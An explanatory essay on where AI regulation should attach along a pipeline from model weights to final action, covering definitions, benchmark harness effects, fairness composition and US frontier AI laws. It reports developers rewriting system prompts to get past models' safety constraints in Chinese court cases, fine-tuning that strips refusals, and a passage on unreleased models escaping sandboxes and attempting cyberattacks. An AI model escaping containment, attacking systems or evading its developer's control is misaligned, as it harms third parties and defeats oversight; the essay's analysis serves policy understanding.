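# Where regulation should attach in an AI pipeline: the model, its output or the final action

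## What happens between a model's weights and an action?

An AI pipeline is the series of steps that leads from a trained model to an event in the world, such as a bank refusing a loan, a pump changing a dose or a chatbot sending an email. Engineers usually add rules, filters and settings around the model, and often a person looks at the result before anyone acts on it. Different people build and run these parts, sometimes in different companies and countries.

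Lawmakers regulating AI have to choose where a legal duty applies along the chain from a model's weights to an action. This point, the regulatory boundary, determines what somebody must test, document or submit for approval. Laws on the most capable AI models, bank supervision, medical device law and rules on automated decisions all place it differently. Wherever it is placed, the rest of the chain can still change, and a company can sometimes use that freedom to avoid a rule without making the people affected any safer.

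### A loan application

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. Some months earlier, the bank or its software supplier ran a training program on the records of past borrowers. The program adjusted a large set of numbers, called weights, until a calculation using them predicted fairly well who had failed to repay. The model consists of these weights and the architecture, which is the plan for combining them with an input.

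The model takes a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns 0.08, an estimated 8 percent chance that she will default. This number is the raw output, which the model produces before anyone decides whether to lend to her.

Wrapper logic, which is everything between the model's raw output and the final action, turns the number into a decision. This bank approves applicants who score below 0.07, refuses those above 0.10 and sends the cases in between to a loan officer. Under a hand-written rule, it also refuses anyone who has held their job for under six months, whatever the score. The woman's score falls between the two cutoffs and she has worked in the same place for four years, so her file goes to the officer, who reads it and refuses the loan, which is the final action.

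Now a manager lowers the refusal line from 0.10 to 0.075. The next applicant who scores 0.08 gets an automatic refusal, and no officer opens the file. The weights haven't changed, and the model would have given this applicant the same score before the line moved.

### The same stages in a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which its developer has trained to predict text and then to imitate examples of good answers. Its raw output is text. The wrapper has more parts than the bank's. The operator writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that is placed before every message and that users rarely see. Retrieval software may fetch documents and add them to the input. Filters check what users type or what the model returns. Tool permissions determine whether the text can trigger other actions. If a shop lets its chatbot issue refunds of up to 50 euros, the final action can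 be a payment, but without that permission the same raw output is only displayed as text.

The model, the wrapper logic and the interface together make up the system, and one model can be part of very different systems. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These topics include certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On average, the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 can therefore answer some requests that Fable 5 would pass to Opus 4.8, even though Mythos 5 and Fable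 5 share their weights.

| Stage | Who usually controls it | Who can inspect it | How cheaply it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and weights | The bank's modelling team or its vendor; for a chatbot, the AI developer | The developer, and outsiders only if the developer gives them access | Retraining a large language model is slow and costly; a credit model takes far less, and so does light further training |
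| Raw output | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs it; an applicant or user may never see it | It shifts only when the weights, the input or a setting does |
| Thresholds, rules, prompts, filters, tool permissions | The bank or the application's developer | The operator; outsiders mostly see the effects | Often minutes, by editing a number or a line of text |
| Human review | The bank or the operator | Managers, and auditors who have the logs | Good review needs staff and time; cutting it back needs a memo |
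| Final action | The bank or the operator, sometimes the user | The person affected, and a court | The bank can reverse a refusal; nobody can unsend an email |

Real supply chains are less tidy than the table. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) describes the boundary between roles as rarely clear-cut, since customers adapt systems after delivery. For example, a bank that retrains a vendor's model on data about its own borrowers takes on part of the developer's role.

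### Where a duty could attach

A legislator has five main candidates, and each calls for a different test.

- A duty on the weights would require tests of what the model can do for anyone who holds the file, including someone who removes the filters or trains it further.
- A duty on the raw output would require tests of the scores or texts as the model returns them, for instance error rates for different groups of applicants.
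- A duty on the whole system would require tests of the product as users meet it, with its prompt, thresholds and filters in place.
- A duty on the final action would require checks on the refusals, payments or doses themselves, and on whether the person affected got a lawful and correct result.
- A duty on the company would require an audit of how it assesses risks, keeps records and responds to incidents, across everything it builds.

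Lawmakers can regulate at more than one point in the pipeline. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues for regulating the system built around a model as well as the model itself. Most applications built on a large model, such as language tutors or customer service agents, do little to advance what AI can do. But some integrators add a great deal of capability through the software around the model, especially in coding, cybersecurity or machine learning research. The paper proposes that these integrators could run evaluations and add safeguards much as model developers do now. This supports a selective duty on systems, since a uniform one would require the same tests for a language tutor.

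### Evasion, and redesigns that lower the risk

Evasion here means a redesign or relabelling that takes a pipeline outside a rule's scope without lowering the risk the rule is meant to reduce.

A hypothetical rule meant to protect people from wrong refusals covers only refusals made with no human involvement. A bank's software refuses 1,000 applicants a month, 80 of them wrongly. The bank hires a clerk who confirms every refusal with a click. This is evasion, because the rule no longer applies but 80 people a month are still wrongly refused. A second bank with the same software and error rate hires officers with the time and authority to overturn refusals, and they correct 50 of the 80 mistakes. The rule no longer applies to this bank either, but the bank has removed most of the harm.

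Both banks can show a human step, so the only way to tell them apart is to count wrong refusals before and after it. The definition doesn't depend on motive either, because the first bank's applicants are no better off even if it hired its clerk in good faith.

### Where the model stops

A rule that attaches to "the model" needs an agreed boundary for the model, and there isn't one. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards, technical and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and found that the model definitions often described a model only through its relation to a system. They add in the paper's conference abstract that the EU AI Act uses "AI model" to define "general-purpose AI model"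 but doesn't define "AI model" itself.

They trace much of the confusion to the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose definitions informed the EU AI Act and American and international standards. In 2019 the OECD's experts described a model as a representation of the outside world, and used a separate term, "operational logic", for how a system turns inputs into outputs. A 2022 diagram replaced the label "operational logic" with "AI model". By 2024 the OECD counted input-output functions in general as models.

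The manager who moved the bank's refusal line changed the model only if "the model" means the whole route from application to answer, rather than just the part that returns 0.08. The outer boundary of the system was also unsettled. Sun and colleagues observe that, on a strict reading of the 2019 text, software that produces a credit score is not an AI system by itself, because it does not include the bank staff who act on the score.

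Their own proposal distinguishes models from systems by what training produces. A model is the trained parameters and their architecture. A system is one or more models, an interface to the environment, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. A component is classified by whether it belongs to the system and whether it consists of trained parameters.

| Component | Where Sun and colleagues put it |
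|---|---|
| Weights | Model |
| Adapter (a small set of extra trained weights attached to a frozen model) | Model, since it adjusts the model's parameters and has no use alone |
| System prompt | Outside the model: it is text, with no trained parameters |
| User's prompt | Outside both: it is data that passes through |
| Retrieval | Outside the model; the database can be part of the system |
| Filter made of hand-written rules | System |
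| Filter that is itself a trained network | Can count as a model |

The test's main attraction is that it is easy to apply. It sorts components by how engineers made them, not by how much they affect the result. A system prompt therefore falls outside the model, even though Sun and colleagues accept that it "greatly influences" how a system makes inferences. The problem is clearest with filters, because a list of banned words and a trained classifier can do the same job, yet an engineer who replaces one with the other may move the safeguard into or out of the model. The definitions also cover only neural networks, so they do not settle what to call a bank's hand-built scorecard. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools available to an AI agent belong to the system.

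Companies use the terms even more loosely. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and "System Cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues argue that such packaging should not change anyone's legal status, so a company that sells a model as part of a bundle remains a model provider. They treat the line between model and system as a tool that is useful as long as an identifiable party carries each obligation.

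Data can be divided the same way. Training data belongs with the model it shaped, and data that software looks up at runtime belongs with the system. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, had collected more than 50 billion facial images by 2024. A US settlement restricted access to its database of faceprints but left the company free to sell the recognition algorithm without them. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted the ChatGPT service, although part of its complaint concerned the model's weights, because OpenAI had used personal data in training. OpenAI got the service restored by adding transparency and user-rights measures, and did not publicly clarify whether it had removed that data.

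### The AlienChat case

Courts have begun to face this question in criminal cases. AlienChat was a Chinese companion app whose two developers connected a language model from abroad to a paid chat service. When police arrested them in April 2024, the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). In a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, investigators classed 3,618 (29 percent) as obscene. The chats classed as obscene involved 141 of the 150 users, and the developers had collected more than 3.63 million yuan in fees, according to 扬子晚报 (Yangtse Evening Post)'s *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026).

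In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted both of producing obscene material for profit, sentencing one to four years and the other to 18 months. It found that they had written and modified system prompts to get past the model's ethical constraints. The defence blamed the model, arguing that the foreign models of the time were prone to explicit replies and that one developer had edited the prompt only to make the chatbot cleverer and more responsive to users' emotional needs. But his lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, acknowledged to the South China Morning Post that the prompt told the model to expect explicit sexual content.

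An experiment could distinguish between these accounts by running the same model with and without the developers' prompt and counting the obscene replies. 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily story, reports that Zhou asked the appeal court for a test of this sort. At the second appeal hearing, in May 2026, an expert the court had found testified, mainly about whether the model had obvious defects.

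Sun and colleagues, writing before the appeal ended, read the first judgment as placing the fault with the application's developers rather than the underlying model. They say everyone agreed that the model could write explicit text, and the dispute was over why the app did so regularly and at scale. Their definitions lead to the same answer, because the developers had changed the prompt and the configuration around an unmodified model. They claim only that the definitions help sort evidence about deployment choices from evidence about the model's own tendencies. That seems right. A criminal court starts from a harm and can weigh intent, so it can convict without defining "model", but a regulator who demands tests before release must first say what to test.

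Prosecutors originally charged only the dissemination of obscene material. The district court changed the offence to production because AI service providers should bear a producer's responsibility for generated content, according to Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. The appeal ended on 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, reported for the Beijing News that the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court kept both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material. The final conviction therefore covers both making the text and delivering it to users.

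Some lawyers deny that the developers produced anything. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that they supplied a tool and at most helped users, whom nobody had charged. A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, faced a similar argument in a case described in *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报 [Legal Daily], 2026). Six people had rewritten system prompts to break a base model's restrictions, then added role cards and an image generator. The court reasoned that users chose the characters and typed the requests, but only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said that a generative model, which usually comes with safety filters, is not in itself a criminal tool. Her reasoning relies on the defendants having broken through a safeguard, so it gives less guidance on an operator who takes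 a permissive model and adds nothing to it.

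## Why does testing one stage not settle whether the whole pipeline is safe?

The judges in Shanghai and Yuyao could examine text that users had already received. A regulator who asks for tests before release has no such record, so someone has to run part of the pipeline and work out from the results how the rest will behave. A line of notation helps to show how far that can go:

action = g(f(x), context)

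The model, f, takes an input x and returns a raw output, f(x). The wrapper logic, g, takes that output and the context, meaning any other facts that affect the result, and returns the final action. In the loan example, f(x) was 0.08, the context included the applicant's four years in her job, and g included both the cutoffs and the officer who read her file. The manager who moved the refusal cutoff changed g but not f.

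A test of the model, f, measures how closely its raw output matches the truth. The error rate of the final actions also depends on the wrapper, g, and the same f can be used with many different wrappers. A test of the whole pipeline does measure that error rate, but only for one pair of f and g, and only for the kinds of cases in the test. If either part changes, the result no longer applies to the pipeline in use.

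### The same model at two thresholds

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 will deteriorate. A model gives each patient a risk score, and software alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold.

| Wrapper logic | Deteriorating patients caught | False alarms among the other 9,500 | Total alerts | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold | 400 (80%) | 950 (10%) | 1,350 | 100 |
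| Stricter threshold | 250 (50%) | 190 (2%) | 440 | 250 |
| Looser threshold, with a fifth of alerts suppressed at random | 320 (64%) | 760 (8%) | 1,080 | 180 |

The weights are identical in all three rows. It isn't obvious which threshold is safer, because at the looser one 70 percent of alerts are false, and nurses who get too many false alarms may stop responding. How many alerts the ward can handle depends on its staffing, a part of the context that a test of the model doesn't cover.

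In the last row, the hospital tries to spare its nurses some alerts with a crude rule that drops one in five, whatever the score. Misses rise from 100 to 180. If the hospital had instead used the looser threshold for three quarters of its patients and the stricter one for the rest, it would have had the same 8 percent false alarm rate but caught 72.5 percent of the deteriorating patients and missed about 138. So roughly half of the 80 extra misses were avoidable at that false alarm rate, and no test of the model could find them because they come from the rule.

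Testing the model at every threshold is still worthwhile because it shows the hospital the available trade-offs. As long as a higher score means a higher risk, no rule that uses only the score can beat them. A rule that also uses other information, such as a nurse's worry about a patient, might do better.

A new model can do as much damage as a new rule. Say the looser threshold is 0.2 and the stricter one is 0.4. The vendor ships an update that ranks the patients exactly as before but halves every score. On any test of ranking, the update does as well as the old model. But the hospital leaves its threshold at 0.2, which now picks out only the patients who used to score 0.4 or more, so misses rise from 100 to 250. Real alert tools can change in both ways, and medical device law has to deal with that.

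### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Fairness can also disappear when decisions combine. In another invented example, an employer screens applicants with two models, each of which selects half of group A and half of group B. An auditor who looks at either model alone finds equal selection rates.

Suppose an employer uses two models, each of which selects half of group A and half of group B, and interviews only people whom both models select. In group A the models always agree, so 50 percent get an interview. In group B their choices are independent of each other, so only 25 percent do. If the employer instead interviews anyone whom either model selects, group A stays at 50 percent and group B rises to 75 percent. Changing "both" to "either" in the code that combines the models' decisions therefore reverses which group is worse off. To predict this, an auditor would have to know how often the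 models agree within each group, which separate tests of each model don't measure.

The computer scientists Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved general results of this kind. They mostly use a standard called individual fairness, under which similar people must have similar chances. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition is

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

where p(u) and p(v) are two people's chances of a yes, and D(u, v) is a number between 0 and 1 for how different they are in ways that matter to the task. One of their examples has two students with qualifications of 0.5 and 0.01, so their difference D is 0.49. A college that admits each student with a probability equal to their qualification just meets the condition. Now both students apply to two such colleges. The stronger student's chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75, while the weaker student's is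 about 0.02. The gap has grown to 0.73, although each college is fair by itself.

Stages that perform different tasks can also produce an unfair result together, even if each is fair on its own. Dwork and Ilvento describe ten equally qualified students whom a university has admitted. Two can pay from family money or a private scholarship, five need help with a quarter of the tuition and three need all of it. The aid office has limited funds, so it offers every student a full package with the same probability. Both offices treat the ten alike, but the two with money can attend regardless, while the other eight can attend only if they receive an offer.

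Averages for large groups can hide harm to smaller groups within them. In one advertising example, sellers of household goods outbid a recruiter for the attention of new mothers, so the recruiter's job ads reach too few women. The recruiter then bids more for women in general, which makes the overall rates for women and men equal again, but the extra ads go to women who are not new mothers. The recruiter may not be allowed to collect data on who is a parent, and then an audit of its own system would miss the problem.

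These proofs show that fair parts *can* combine unfairly, but they don't establish how often real ones do. They also assume that someone can supply the measure D, and Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that the need for such a measure is the main practical barrier to using individual fairness.

If the first classifier is individually fair and the later steps, g, use only its output, f(x), and no context, the whole pipeline is individually fair too. The bank's rule against applicants with under six months in a job does use context, so a fair credit model would not guarantee fair lending there. Dwork and Ilvento also show that components that appear unfair can form a fair system if someone combines them carefully. They conclude that testing components alone cannot establish whether the system is fair or unfair.

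### When the wrapper supplies the safety

Sometimes the finished product is much safer than the model inside it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers send a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests. The model answers 300, and a filter stops 95 percent of those answers, so only 15 reach the user. If the developer then publishes the model's weights, the filter stays on the developer's servers, and anyone who downloads the weights gets a model that answers 300 of the 1,000 requests.

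Testing the whole system would have given a failure rate of 1.5 percent, and testing the model alone would have given 30 percent. Both figures are correct, but the lower one matters to the chatbot's customers and the higher one matters if the weights leak.

Even 300 may be too low for a determined user, who can train the refusals away. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI at the point of use and found that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) removes controls built into the weights. Controls that a hosting platform runs outside the model can persist, but they lose much of their force once people run a model on their own hardware.

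Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shares its weights with the less restricted Mythos 5 but hands risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged at Fable 5's release that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's cybersecurity abilities to cause serious damage. It set the safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to Axios, Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the risky requests. Fable 5's safety therefore depends partly on Opus 4.8's limits. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with a more capable model, the old test results would no longer apply, even if Fable 5's own weights stayed the same.

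A model's safety score also depends on how testers present the requests. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) took 160 harmful requests from a safety benchmark and wrote 20 versions of each, which asked for the same thing but differed in formatting and surrounding instructions. They gave these to 11 language models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and an automated judge sorted the 35,200 responses into refusals and dangerous answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied between versions by at least 5 percentage points, or eight of the 160 responses. For Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by as much as 20 points, or 32 responses.

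Many applications insert a user's request into a template before the model receives it, so the wording around the request is often part of the wrapper. An operator who edits the template could shift the refusal rate by accident. Stanovsky and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that regulators should stop relying on benchmarks and require human oversight wherever the stakes are high. The experiment doesn't seem to support that conclusion. The models are small by current standards, and a spread of 5 points is a reason to test many wordings and report the worst result, rather than to give up testing.

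### What the wrapper adds to fixed weights

The wrapper can change what a model is able to do, as well as how often the pipeline makes mistakes. Engineers use "harness" and "scaffold" for software that calls a model many times, runs its tools and manages the information kept between calls.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses around the same model. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

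| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and rounded cost | Provider Adapter: score and rounded cost |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

A tester who used only the standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5 percent for a model that can score almost 100 percent. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it lets people compare models from different companies on equal terms, and now reports both scores. It also tried a third harness that let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners. It treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

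OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth as many output tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI had an interest in explaining a poor score, but ARC Prize's later runs on GPT-6 Astra suggest the same effect.

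This makes leaderboards hard to interpret. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent in September. The earlier score came from the official harness, while the later one matches the score obtained with the Provider Adapter. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in the official harness, so a large part of the apparent jump came from the wrapper around the model.

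The same weights can also achieve more when given more computation at run time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. In their main experiment, they gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple harness and far more tokens than usual, with five runs at each task under each set of conditions. They also drew on two sets of cybersecurity tests with an overlapping group of models.

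| Benchmark | Usual token budget, at most | Larger budget | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
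| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

HealthBench scores barely changed, even with more than 600 times the usual budget. The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On a set of hacking exercises, though, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so the test did not measure their limit.

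The models also did better when they could submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right. Some of this gain comes from counting the best of several tries. But feedback is realistic for some dangerous tasks. For example, an attacker who tries a password finds out at once whether it works. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report performance across a range of budgets and state the rules on feedback and resubmission. A law that sets a pass mark therefore needs to specify the budget at which it applies. Their results are a lower bound, since they tried only one kind of harness and a more elaborate one might have done better.

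It can be difficult to tell whether an agent improved because of a clever harness or because of extra computation. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that asks an agent to report when it is having difficulty and then lets it continue. The scaffold used more tokens than the baseline in every comparison, and within each ARC-AGI-3 set-up the versions with higher average scores also cost more. The extra computation might explain the gains, or it might result from them, since an agent that reaches further levels has more left to play. Neither explanation fits ARC Prize's comparison of two harnesses well, because the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens than the other on the games that both solved at the same effort setting.

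A strong model can also write the harness for a weaker one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports 72 such runs, with large gains on tasks such as working out what people believe about each other's beliefs. The strong model does the hard reasoning once and turns it into instructions and rules for the weaker model to follow. The gains were smaller when the weaker model was already good, because it had fewer mistakes to correct and the harness could disrupt correct answers. A compute threshold would not capture any of this improvement, because it counts only the operations used in training.

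Developers may not be able to train such gains into the model's weights, where a test of the model would find them. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. One example is the problem of deciding whether a map of one-way streets has a route from one place to another. A harness can query the model for the streets that leave each junction, keep a list of the places reached and repeat until it has an answer. Each call needs only a trivial lookup, but together the calls can solve any problem in the class NL, which includes the route problem. Under a widely believed conjecture, no model of fixed depth can do the same in a single pass, however its developer trains it.

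In experiments with small models and simple harnesses, a model trained on records of the harness's runs did significantly worse than the harness itself. A larger model, an easier task or longer written reasoning narrowed the gap. But the length of the reasoning is usually also a run-time setting, so an operator can change it after the test without changing the weights.

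## What do frontier AI laws and proposals attach to: weights, developers or deployment?

Laws on the most capable models, usually called frontier AI laws, mostly apply before a model has a wrapper, even though much depends on the wrapper. These laws are about catastrophes, and California's law addresses any single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A rule against harm on that scale may come too late if it waits for a finished product.

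### Why the rules start before release

A model's weights are stored as a file that can be copied. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who steals the file gets the model without the developer's filters, and a developer who publishes the file can't recall it.

Companies also use their models long before they sell them. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes several incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their sandboxes (sealed test environments) inside AI companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. In one, 700 OpenAI agents hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. A law that applied only to products on the market would not have covered these incidents.

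Another reason is that users would have little ability to detect a model's tendency to deceive people, which would probably arise during training, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If the worry is that a model might defraud its own user, it makes little sense to put the duty on the user.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". It defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so a company that uses its own model in-house has not deployed it. The law therefore covers internal use in separate clauses.

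### How to count training compute

A rule that applies this early needs a trigger that somebody can check before anyone knows what the model can do. Most legislators have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 35 trillion tokens, needs about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations. That just passes 10²⁶, the commonest American threshold.

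An outsider can roughly estimate training compute from the hardware instead. For example, 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days.

Compute is an attractive proxy because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and few companies can afford enough to reach the legal thresholds. Developers also know roughly how much they will use before training begins. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, and to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. It would be hard for a trigger based on dangerous abilities to meet either condition, because nobody can measure those abilities until the model exists.

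Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research shows catastrophe becoming likely at 10²⁶ training operations. Supporters of an earlier California bill chose that number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. The EU uses 10²⁵ for its top tier.

Training compute is also getting harder to count. When legislators first proposed these thresholds, the standard view was that about 99 percent of it went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent, mostly because of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a statute would have to settle, such as whether to count the compute one model uses to write training data for another, whether to count the work lost when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all use of a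 model becomes training if the model keeps learning after release. If two states answered differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other, and a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to prefer the method that counts less compute.

### California, New York and the export rule

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using compute that cost over $100 million. The legislature added the cost condition because compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed number of operations would eventually cover ordinary models. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage.

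SB 1047 also applied to modified copies of models. If another firm combined a covered model with other software, or fine-tuned it with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's safety duties extended to it. If the firm used more than that and spent over $10 million, the result was a new covered model, and the firm took on a developer's duties. These rules left few gaps, but they made companies that publish weights partly responsible for what others did with them.

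SB 53, which became law in September 2025, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ but drops the cost condition, the general duty of care and the rules on derivatives. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework that covers risk assessment, the security of unreleased weights and internal use, and must send the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.

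SB 53 binds the developer before and at release, but gives California no power to stop a model. Its incident rule is also weak on stolen weights, because theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. By then, the weights may have been copied many times.

Confusingly, SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers outputs from its inputs. This definition could cover much of the wrapper logic around a model. In practice, the compute threshold narrows the law's scope, because only compute used for training counts towards it.

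New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amendment replaced a compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with a revenue-based one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The Act binds developers of frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

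The US export control instead attached to the weights themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless the weights were published. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule did not cover foreign customers who used such a model over the internet, because they never received the weights. A developer could also have escaped the rule by publishing the weights for everyone. That would have been worse than evasion as defined earlier, because it would have increased the risk.

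### What the federal proposals would let the government block

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that signalled more oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The White House has also told a handful of companies about a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but, according to the IAPP, has not published the details.

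The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party. It was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

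The FRONTIER Act uses 10²⁶ operations as its basic trigger, then adds duties as developers get bigger.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over three years, with affiliates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Published safety framework, yearly outside audit, regular summaries of internal-use risks |
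| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Assessment by a licensed outside body at least every six months |

Unlike in California, any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a reportable incident, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet.

The Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment if any of these presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect when the developer receives it and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach could carry up to ten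 years in prison.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary may also base a restriction on whether specified safeguards are present. For example, an order could forbid a developer to offer a model without its cybersecurity filter but still allow the filtered version to be sold. A duty triggered by training compute can therefore lead to a restriction on a single configuration of a system.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending (Quartz, 2026). On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill's main test would let the government block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable,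 imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

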